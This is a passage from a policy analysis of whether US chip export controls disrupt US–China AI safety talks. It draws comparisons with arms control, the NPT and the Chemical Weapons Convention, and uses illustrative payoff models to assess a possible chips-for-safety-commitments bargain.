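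This weakens the contrast between climate as a shared problem and AI as a contested one. Solar technology is a commercial product, and access to it will also be restricted if the October proposal takes effect. Climate still differs from AI because a government can promise to cut emissions without discussing who may buy solar manufacturing equipment. Climate is also much less military, though both governments now discuss it in terms of national security.

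### Nuclear talks and arms sales to Taiwan

China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it would hold off on another round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. It said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). The State Department replied that linking the two subjects undermined strategic stability. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages that the US government had announced since the November talks, worth a little over $1 billion in total. They included drones, military electronics and spare parts for F-16 fighters.

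None of the items on that list would have come up in a negotiation about warheads. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, argues that China may have had reasons other than Taiwan, pointing to the foreign ministry's fuller explanation and the disappointing results of earlier talks. Later events give his suspicion some support. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, an October 2026 report, puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American one at about 5,000, and says that Beijing still refuses any discussion that might limit its build-up. Beijing may therefore have used the quarrel over Taiwan as an excuse to avoid negotiating limits.

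If the quarrel was only an excuse, settling it wouldn't have brought the talks back. Likewise, if China refuses to discuss limits on AI training "because of chip controls", that could be a real condition or a polite way to say no. One way to tell is to see whether Beijing will accept smaller steps while the quarrel continues. It has begun to do so on nuclear weapons. According to Scripps News, Chinese officials first suggested that each country visit the other's nuclear sites. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, though the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement. Xi didn't repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first.

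Concern about AI has led to modest progress on nuclear risk outside the traditional treaties, which have stalled, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might be easier to reach than agreements on nuclear weapons or AI alone. So the more contested technology may not always be the harder one to discuss.

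### Uranium technology: a right to share and a club that refuses

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, unlike the test ban and the climate talks, required governments to regulate goods that some of them were refusing to sell to others. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Under Article IV, every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to do so must take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.

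The trouble is that a plant for enriching uranium can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. To make one kilogram of uranium at 90 percent, which is weapons grade, a plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste does about 193 units of work:

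| Stage | Separative work | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.7 percent) to reactor fuel (4.5 percent) | about 147 units | 76 percent |
| Reactor fuel to weapons grade (90 percent) | about 46 units | 24 percent |

A country that has exercised its right to make ordinary reactor fuel has already done about three quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on lists of sensitive items and conditions for selling them. Their guidelines call for particular restraint in selling enrichment technology, even when the buyer is a treaty member under inspection.

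Developing countries, most insistently Iran, complained that a private club was taking away what the treaty had promised them. The suppliers' best answer is that Article IV protects only peaceful use that conforms to the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons, and that a right to nuclear energy doesn't oblige any particular country to sell a centrifuge. I find that answer legally respectable, but it doesn't help a country that can't find a seller. The suppliers also weakened their case in 2008, when they exempted India from their rule against nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections. India had stayed outside the treaty, yet it got access that members had been told to earn.

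The treaty has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), and only one member, North Korea, has left it and built a bomb. But the treaty's promise of peaceful use is under strain. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and insists that its programme is civilian, and the US and Israel have bombed its nuclear facilities. The 2015 review failed over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 review failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

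*A Broken Bargain?*, from the British think tank BASIC, warns that governments increasingly see disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use as separate duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, when each was meant to be given in exchange for the others. Linking obligations can hold an agreement together, because a country that gains nothing from one part may stay for what it gains from another.

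The NPT has a major limitation as a model for AI, because the nuclear rivals jointly refused to sell to third countries. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China joined in 2004. With AI chips, the United States is refusing to sell to China, whose signature it would need on any agreement.

### Chemicals: the closest commercial match

Chemical weapons can be made from ordinary industrial chemicals. Thiodiglycol, which is used in ballpoint ink and textile dyes, can be turned into mustard gas in one step. In the 1980s Iraq bought such chemicals and equipment from Western companies and used the resulting weapons against Iran. Australia responded in 1985 by bringing exporting countries together to coordinate their licensing. The Australia Group, as it became known, now has more than 40 members, including the United States but not China or Russia.

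Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, gave up chemical weapons and opened their civilian chemical plants to inspection. The rules for a plant depend on how much of a chemical it handles. Governments must declare any plant that handles more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year, and plants that handle more than ten tonnes are liable to routine inspection. In exchange, members agree in Article XI not to maintain restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with one another that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken".

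Iran, Pakistan, Cuba and China, among others, argued that the Australia Group's controls were just such restrictions, since they applied to countries that had renounced chemical weapons and accepted inspectors. Australia had tried to settle the matter in 1992, while the convention was still being negotiated, by promising on the group's behalf to review the controls with the aim of removing them for convention members in full compliance. The promise helped win support for the convention, but the controls stayed. The group responds that it licenses exports and seldom refuses them, and that every member of the convention has a duty not to help anyone make chemical weapons. In 2021 China took a broader version of the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted its resolution on peaceful uses of technology despite American opposition.

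Even so, the critics joined the convention and stayed in it. The convention has 193 parties, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and Western governments accuse Russia of doing so, but neither case resulted from the dispute over exports. India, once a critic of the Australia Group, joined the group in 2018.

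This is good evidence that an agreement can survive when some members deny others the goods it regulates. It is weaker evidence about AI, because by the 1990s the great powers had little military use for chemical weapons. Moscow and Washington had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. Neither Washington nor Beijing talks about frontier AI as something it can spare.

### The case that failed

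The balance of power in AI may most closely resemble the one behind a failed 1946 plan to control nuclear technology. In June of that year, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with uranium mining. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Neither side accepted the other's order, and in August the United States enacted a law forbidding officials to share nuclear secrets even with Britain.

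The United States was denying the Soviet Union the same technology that the agreement would regulate, and it is now doing the same to China with advanced chips. But Stalin had already ordered a bomb programme and might have refused any plan, so that overlap alone may not explain the plan's failure.

### How AI compares

| Case | Central to military rivalry | Denied to the other side | Sold by private firms for general use | Did linkage interrupt cooperation? |
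| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic control plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No agreement to interrupt |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | No, beyond ordinary secrecy | No | No |
| Climate, 2021–23 | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes, over Taiwan |
| US–China nuclear talks, 2023–24 | Yes | No, beyond ordinary secrecy | No | Yes, over Taiwan |
| Solar technology, 2026 | Slightly | Yes, if China's proposal takes effect | Yes | No sign so far |
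| NPT and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes | Yes, mostly to third countries | Partly | Strained it, but the treaty survives |
| Chemical Weapons Convention and Australia Group | Little by the 1990s | Yes, through licences | Yes | No |
| AI, 2026 | Yes | Yes for chips, partly for models | Yes | Sometimes |

A government can make cooperation on one subject depend on a dispute over another, even when the two don't overlap. Beijing suspended climate talks over a visit to Taiwan and nuclear talks over fighter jet parts.

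Overlap isn't enough to prevent cooperation either. The test ban restricted the central weapons of the Cold War, yet neither side held it up until other disputes were settled. Members of the chemical convention kept admitting inspectors while other members restricted what they could buy. But overlap did shape the original bargains. Both the NPT and the chemical convention include a promise about peaceful trade because countries that expected to be refused the goods asked for one.

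Governments have regulated technologies that were military, commercial or withheld from rivals. AI is unusual in being all three at once, and one of the two governments that would have to agree is withholding it from the other. China also knows from the Chemical Weapons Convention that a promise of open trade can go unfulfilled. If American negotiators offered a similar clause on chips, Beijing would probably want the export licences before it gave up anything in return.

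## What happened to AI talks when chip controls tightened?

US–China talks on AI followed changes in American chip controls less closely than one might expect. If Beijing treated AI talks the way it had treated climate and nuclear talks, it should have cancelled or refused a meeting after each new control and been more willing to meet after each relaxation. Between October 2023 and November 2026, the US tightened its controls several times and loosened them at least twice, while the two governments started talking about AI, stopped, and started again.

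### October 2023: a new control, then an agreement to talk

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Three days later China announced that exporters would need permits for some kinds of graphite, a battery material whose supply it dominates. But Chinese officials kept attending meetings about AI. China joined the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, and on 15 November Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI.

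Xi raised chip controls at that meeting. According to the Chinese account, he told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously harmed China's interests, and that Washington was trying to hold back China's development by stifling its technology. The White House said Biden answered that the US would continue to prevent advanced technology from being used against it. Despite this disagreement, the two leaders agreed that afternoon to hold talks on AI.

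This is the clearest example in the period of the two governments keeping AI safety separate from the chip dispute, though the promise required very little of Beijing. The presidents also restored military contacts and cooperation against drug trafficking, which Beijing had cut after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The AI talks may have been one part of a general effort to repair the relationship.

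### Geneva, May 2024: one meeting and no second

Officials took six months to arrange the first round of talks. On 7 May 2024, the Commerce Department revoked some of the remaining licences that let American companies sell chips to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The Chinese delegation still attended the talks on 14 May, the day Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors, electric cars and other goods.

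Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, with colleagues from the science ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. Afterwards, the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had stated a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides issued no joint statement.

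The two governments held no second round of AI talks while Biden was president. Former members of his administration blame Beijing for tying safety to chips, which is plausible because Washington had revoked chip export licences a week before the first round. But Beijing never announced that it was suspending the AI talks, as it did when it halted nuclear talks in July 2024 and gave its reason. The Chinese account of National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan's visit to Beijing that August still listed a second round of AI talks, to be held "at an appropriate time". With a US election in November, officials on both sides may also have wondered whether a new administration would honour any agreement they reached.

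Other cooperation on AI continued. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly, and in July the US co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding, but they are evidence that chip controls had not led Beijing to refuse all contact on AI.

### A statement in Lima, and a year without talks

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US had not relaxed its chip controls beforehand. Sixteen days later the Commerce Department tightened them again, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. Analysts widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

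Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement, but it required no meetings, inspections or reports that they could have cancelled. Its survival is evidence that a promise can outlast a new chip control when keeping the promise requires no further contact between the two governments. It can't show whether a working relationship would have lasted too.

In 2025, Donald Trump's first year back in office, the two governments held no formal round of AI talks and fought over tariffs, chips and minerals. At the worst moment, described in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Washington in September extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing replied in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both sides shelved those measures in the truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October.

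Beijing answered American technology controls fairly consistently, by restricting exports of materials that American manufacturers need. It did this with graphite in 2023, gallium and related materials in 2024, and rare earths in 2025. This hurts the United States far more than skipping a discussion of AI risk would. So Beijing did link other issues to chips, but it usually chose minerals. Since no AI talks were under way in December 2024 or October 2025, those two episodes can't show whether Beijing would have let such talks continue.

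### 2026: the AI talks join the trade talks

In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls by opening case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200. In May Trump went to Beijing, where he and Xi agreed to set up a Board of Trade, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive was also in Beijing. The May summit and a later one in Washington together produced agreements on trade and on better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The first formal AI dialogue of Trump's second term came only in September.

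Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks in New York, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks". A fuller Chinese summary of their report, 凤凰网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), adds that he expected to cover both open-weight and closed models, and that AI shared the agenda with trade and rare earths. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chips did not come up, which is notable because rare earths had been Beijing's main leverage against the chip controls. Only the American side has reported this omission, and either side could leave chips out of AI talks while raising them in other meetings.

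The White House and the Chinese State Council released short, nearly identical texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the State Council called it the AI Dialogue and said "in November 2026". *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the channel as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents finished their summit without a formal AI agreement.

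The choice of negotiators may matter more than the text. In Geneva, diplomats and security officials had met only to discuss AI. In New York, the AI dialogue took place inside the eighth round of trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry described it as the first "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same two men were also negotiating tariff cuts and an extension of the truce. This protects the AI talks while both governments want a trade deal, since walking out of one negotiation would upset the others. It also ties them to that deal, because the AI dialogue has no separate forum to return to if the trade talks collapse.

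By 10 November Bessent had somewhat more detailed plans. In a New York speech, he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for evaluating advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

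### A chip rule on Monday and a summit on Thursday

Six days after the speech, on Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department issued the rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. On Tuesday the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. On Wednesday Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which CNA says he had never done for another leader as president. They met for about an hour on Thursday 19 November, the day the rule took effect.

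According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control and that differences they could not resolve for now "should be managed in a constructive way". The account does not mention chips. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that the omission didn't surprise him because Beijing was concentrating on the broad direction of the relationship.

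On Friday Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in major military operations. Nobody wrote the understanding down, so its content depends on his description. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Trump's remarks that week didn't clarify the terms. He told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

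Three days after a new chip control, with a threat of retaliation outstanding, the two presidents still met and reached some kind of understanding on AI. This is evidence against the view that chip controls make AI talks impossible. But the host had invited twenty other leaders to the summit, so he had strong reasons not to quarrel with his most important guest, whatever he planned to do afterwards.

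### After Shenzhen

In the following days Beijing mostly held back. Officials from both countries met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm trade. On 24 November China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban until 27 January 2027, although letting the ban return would have been the obvious countermeasure. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US research organisation, cautioned to VOA that the extension only suspended restrictions aimed at the US, and that China's general licensing requirements remained. The extension also lasts just two months and ends around the same time as the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

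聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report that does not name its source, said that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next AI round and were preparing it within the trade consultations. It is unclear whether the officials met that day, so nobody can yet say whether the round succeeded or the chip rule derailed it.

Relations then got worse. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. On 30 November Beijing placed export controls on some advanced robots and their parts, and hours later three US government departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The robot controls apply to all countries and cite national security, so it is unclear whether they are the countermeasures Beijing had threatened. The next day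 the commerce ministry was still protesting about remote access. A spokesperson also complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States and also runs the Treasury, so his department was sanctioning some of the companies the dialogue concerns.

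| Date | Chip policy | AI talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October–November 2023 | US restricts slower Nvidia chips | Biden and Xi agree a month later to start talks |
| May 2024 | US revokes some Huawei licences | Geneva round goes ahead a week later, with no second round |
| November–December 2024 | US adds memory chips and 140 entities after Lima | Nuclear statement in Lima, which neither side withdraws |
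| 2025 | US restricts the H20, then approves it | No formal round |
| January–May 2026 | US opens case-by-case review for the H200 | Beijing summit, with the first AI dialogue four months later |
| September 2026 | Main controls stay in place | New York dialogue, plan for an incident channel |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access | Shenzhen understanding three days later, outcome of the 27 November round unclear |

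### Why stall in 2024 and carry on in 2026?

#### Chinese chips

Perhaps Beijing now cares less about American chips and so has less reason to protest when Washington restricts their sale. In 2024 Chinese developers had few good substitutes for Nvidia's products. By November 2026 Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200, and Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China.

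This explanation doesn't fit the November rule, which was about chips Chinese companies do want. The companies rent these chips abroad because domestic ones aren't good or plentiful enough, and Beijing was still complaining two weeks later. Beijing also partly caused the low orders for the H200 by capping purchases.

Self-reliance may also change which controls Beijing objects to most. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company, told CNA that China would probably treat it as "a pretty big red line". A country that wants to make its own chips can do without Nvidia's products sooner than it can do without this equipment. If confidence in Chinese chips protected the talks, restricting equipment sales could still end them.

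#### Leaders

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December, whereas Biden and Xi met in person about once a year. Lee thinks Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, which would give Xi a reason to keep him pleased. Trump also accommodated Xi to some extent. American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits. When reporters asked him on 16 November about the split in his administration over China, he replied, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

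Leaders' meetings also explain the course of the AI talks in 2023 and 2024 quite well. Each time Biden and Xi met, they announced something on AI, while the officials who met in Geneva between those summits produced no public results. On this view, the talks stalled in 2024 because no president was pushing them, and chips were the subject of the officials' arguments rather than the cause of the stall. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to step into every dispute. A working dialogue on 27 November would have been a small step toward such institutions.

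The talks may not last if they depend on the two men. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets in January.

#### The truce

In the rare earth fight of October 2025, each government learned how badly the other could hurt it. They had no truce to lose in 2024, but by late 2026 they had one covering tariffs and minerals, and the AI dialogue was part of the same negotiations. Beijing may have left the AI talks alone simply because it was avoiding disruption of any kind. That fits the extension of the minerals suspension, which is hard to explain by any special concern for AI safety.

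The truce explanation overlaps with the one about leaders, because Trump and Xi made the truce. The two could be told apart if a new president kept the truce, or if it lapsed while Trump and Xi stayed friendly. The truce seems to explain the most with the fewest assumptions. It accounts for both Beijing's restraint after the November rule and the survival of the AI talks, without assuming that Beijing stopped caring about chips.

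#### Frightening AI

AI models were much more capable in 2026 than in 2024. Anthropic's Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and Bessent was warning that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. The heads of American AI companies were calling for the two countries to coordinate on safety standards. Fear of such capabilities would plausibly lead both governments to want a way to warn each other, and they agreed to build an incident channel.

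But neither government acted very frightened. In the week before the New York talks, the Chinese foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "spreading panic", according to 凤凰网. After agreeing to the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Fear may well explain why the talks turned to incidents and testing, but it is a less convincing explanation for why they continued after the November rule, since frightened officials can still cancel a meeting to make a point.

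#### Thin talks

China would gain little by leaving a dialogue to "exchange views", and the US would lose little. On this view, the talks survived the chip rule because they weren't important enough for Beijing to use as leverage, and it continued to use minerals for that purpose.

Low stakes can't explain why the two governments kept the dialogue going in 2026, because the Geneva talks in 2024 had at least as little substance and didn't continue. A dialogue with little at stake is easy to keep up but also easy to neglect. The low stakes do limit what anyone should conclude from the dialogue's survival.

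### How much can so few cases show?

Tighter chip controls have not always stopped AI talks. The agreement of November 2023 came a month after a major tightening, and the Shenzhen meeting came three days after another.

Weaker claims are much harder to test. Suppose one person thinks that chip controls usually break talks, so that talks have a 30 percent chance of continuing after each new control. Another thinks that controls rarely matter and puts the chance at 80 percent. I have made these figures up, and the calculation treats the episodes as independent, which they aren't. It multiplies the chances that each view gave to what happened:

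| What happened | "Controls usually break talks" | "Controls rarely matter" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks continued in 2023 and stalled in 2024 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| The same, and talks continued in November 2026 | 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.063 | 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128 |
| The same, but talks stalled in November 2026 | 0.21 × 0.7 = 0.147 | 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 |

Before November 2026, the record slightly favoured the view that chip controls break talks. If the Shenzhen understanding counts as talks continuing, the record now favours the opposite view by about two to one. If only the dialogue between officials counts, and it stalled, the record favours the view that controls break talks by more than four to one. The answer depends on a single meeting whose outcome is unclear, so the record is too short to settle the question.

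Even if the officials failed to meet on 27 November, it would be hard to tell why, because the chip rule, the new tariff and a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China could each be a cause. Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the scandal had probably narrowed the chance of AI safety talks because Beijing could see a fight inside the American government and didn't know whom to talk to.

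The timing of the controls also makes them a poor test of whether tightening disrupts AI talks. Washington chooses when to tighten, and if Trump held back harsher measures before Shenzhen, the rule that came out was one his officials thought the summit could survive. Its effect is therefore weak evidence of what the postponed measures would have done. Almost everything else also changed between 2024 and 2026, including the president, the negotiators, the Chinese chip industry and the models. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the controls from the effects of these other changes.

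The truce is due to end on 10 January 2027, which could help show what the AI dialogue depends on. If the truce lapses without any new chip control and the AI dialogue also stops, the trade talks were probably sustaining the dialogue. If the truce holds but Congress passes the MATCH Act and Beijing then leaves the AI dialogue, it would be the first time China had openly broken off AI talks over chips.

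## Would trading chips for safety commitments work?

Chinese AI companies want more advanced chips, and Washington wants some assurance about what China will do with powerful AI. The two governments could therefore negotiate over chips and safety together instead of trying to keep them apart. In a chips-for-safety deal, the United States would ease its chip controls and China would accept commitments on AI safety. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that Washington should refuse such a deal now, as it did in 2024, though others think it deserves a try.

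### How two bad deals can make a good one

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the famous linkages of their day were attempts by countries to use bargaining power from one field in another. They also gave a less adversarial reason for linking issues, drawn from the economics of exchange. Governments can trade concessions for the same reason people trade goods, which is that they value things differently.

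Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, easing chip controls would leave the United States 3 points worse off and China 5 points better off, while a Chinese safety commitment would leave the United States 4 points better off and China 2 points worse off. These figures are invented.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US eases chip controls | −3 | +5 |
| China makes a safety commitment | +4 | −2 |
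| Both together | +1 | +3 |

Washington would refuse to ease controls for nothing, and Beijing would refuse to make the commitment for nothing. Both would accept the package.

The package works only because China gains more from the chips than the United States loses. If all of China's gain came at America's expense, the two figures would be equal. The difference of 2 has to come from ordinary uses, such as a Chinese hospital reading scans faster, or from Nvidia's sales revenue, which reduces the American loss. People will think this gap is tiny if they see chips mainly as military goods, and large if they see them mainly as commercial goods.

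The deal can also fail because of how the gains are split. In Joseph Grieco's formula, a state's payoff is its own gain minus k times the gap between its rival's gain and its own, where k is its sensitivity to that gap. If the United States gains 1 and China gains 3, the American payoff is 1 − k × 2, so Washington would reject the deal if k is above 0.5.

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, a range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also destroy an existing zone or give one side an advantage. He warned that "unforeseen interrelationships" between issues could change the result.

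Between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon used linkage to get Japan to limit its textile exports, tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, which American forces occupied. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, points out that Nixon refused to tie textiles to security in dealing with Taiwan, although he had similar leverage there. The Japanese case looks more like the use of power than an even exchange. But the trade was at least simple to value, because returning Okinawa didn't change what the textile limits were worth.

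### Evidence from alliances

Testing whether linkage helps is difficult because historians know much more about treaties that governments signed than about talks that failed. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Poast collected data on failed alliance negotiations in Europe and combined them with records of successful ones. He then matched talks that included an offer of trade cooperation with otherwise similar talks that didn't, and compared the results. Between 1860 and 1945, offers of trade cooperation substantially raised the chance of an alliance. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimated the increase at 36 percentage points.

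That is a large effect, but trade offers made no positive difference between 1815 and 1859. Matching also can't rule out that governments offered trade mostly when they already expected to agree.

The bigger problem is that Poast studied countries trying to become allies. Trade makes an ally richer and more useful in a war, so the alliance becomes more valuable, but selling chips to a rival makes the rival stronger, which may make its promises less valuable. The alliance evidence is good support for the idea that packages can close a deal, but it is much less informative about packages in which one half might damage the other.

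Poast's dissertation also covers buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently fought each other. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions than other allied buffer states, and their partners broke the terms less often. An ally that profits from a treaty has something to lose by breaking it. A continuing supply of chips might likewise give Beijing a reason to keep its safety commitments, provided the supply does continue and Washington can cut it off.

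### When chips change what the promise is worth

The table adds each government's two figures, which assumes that easing chip controls doesn't change the value of the safety commitment. Musgrave explicitly makes the same kind of assumption in his own model, which requires the linked issues to be independent, or "orthogonal". He thinks this is reasonable for subjects as far apart as environmental protection and human trafficking. The assumption fails for closely related subjects. For example, if a treaty limits warheads on submarines and a country can put more on bombers, the two limits have to be judged together.

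Chips and AI safety are close. Say that China promises to test every model for dangerous biological skills before release. With many more chips, Chinese companies could train stronger models more often, which leaves more chances for a test to miss something. If Beijing later broke the promise, it could also move faster. Suppose these effects make the commitment worth 2 less to the United States:

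| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US eases chip controls | −3 | +5 |
| China makes a safety commitment | +4 | −2 |
| Loss of value because China has more chips | −2 | 0 |
| Both together | −1 | +3 |

Now Washington refuses. In general, if the loss is x, the American total is 1 − x, so Washington accepts the original package only if x is below 1.

The two countries together still gain 2 in this example, so China could rescue the deal by adding something else, such as a firmer guarantee on rare earths. If the two governments' figures can be compared like sums of money, this would work for any x below 4, above which there is no joint gain to share.

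The effect can also run the other way. If China accepts a cap on giant training runs and lets inspectors see how its data centres use their chips, extra chips would do less harm than Washington feared, because they couldn't go into the runs that worry it most. The chips and the commitment might then be worth more together than separately. Much therefore depends on whether the commitment limits how the chips are used. Unfortunately, Beijing would also lose the most from commitments that do. If China loses 6 from the cap instead of 2, its total falls to −1 and Beijing refuses the deal.

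Environmental economists have faced a similar problem with trade and pollution, which also affect each other. Conconi and Perroni's *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries that trade goods and pollute each other's air. Requiring agreements to cover both subjects made cooperation easier or made no difference in some cases, but not in all.

Governments may not know at first that two issues overlap. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), Haas explained linkage by changes in what governments know and want, which lead them to redraw the boundaries of an "issue". Something similar has happened in American policy on AI chips. Officials came to see graphics processors, once a product for video games, as the main ingredient of a strategic technology, so decisions about chip licences became decisions about AI. A future discovery could lead governments to redraw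 the boundary again. If developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from small amounts of compute, an agreement that traded chips for safety commitments would have been based on a mistaken view of how much chips matter.

### What would Washington be buying?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023 but returned from an eight-day book tour in China in 2026 with doubts about them. He told The Wire China that he wouldn't give up the controls unilaterally, but that loosening them to win a safety agreement "would be a trade worth considering".

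The agreement he has in mind is fairly demanding. Each government would review powerful models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow developers to publish the weights of dangerous ones. He thinks other countries would have to go along because none has a complete set of AI technology of its own.

Mallaby's case depends on a low estimate of what the controls achieve. He puts Chinese developers about six months behind American ones and doubts that this lead matters much, since companies and armies take longer than that to put a new model to use. He also treats rivalry with another power and the spread of dangerous technology as separate problems. During the Cold War, deterrence dealt with the Soviet Union, while non-proliferation dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons to others. He thinks terrorists and criminals using AI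 are now the likelier threat, and that China's help against them is worth more than a small lead over China.

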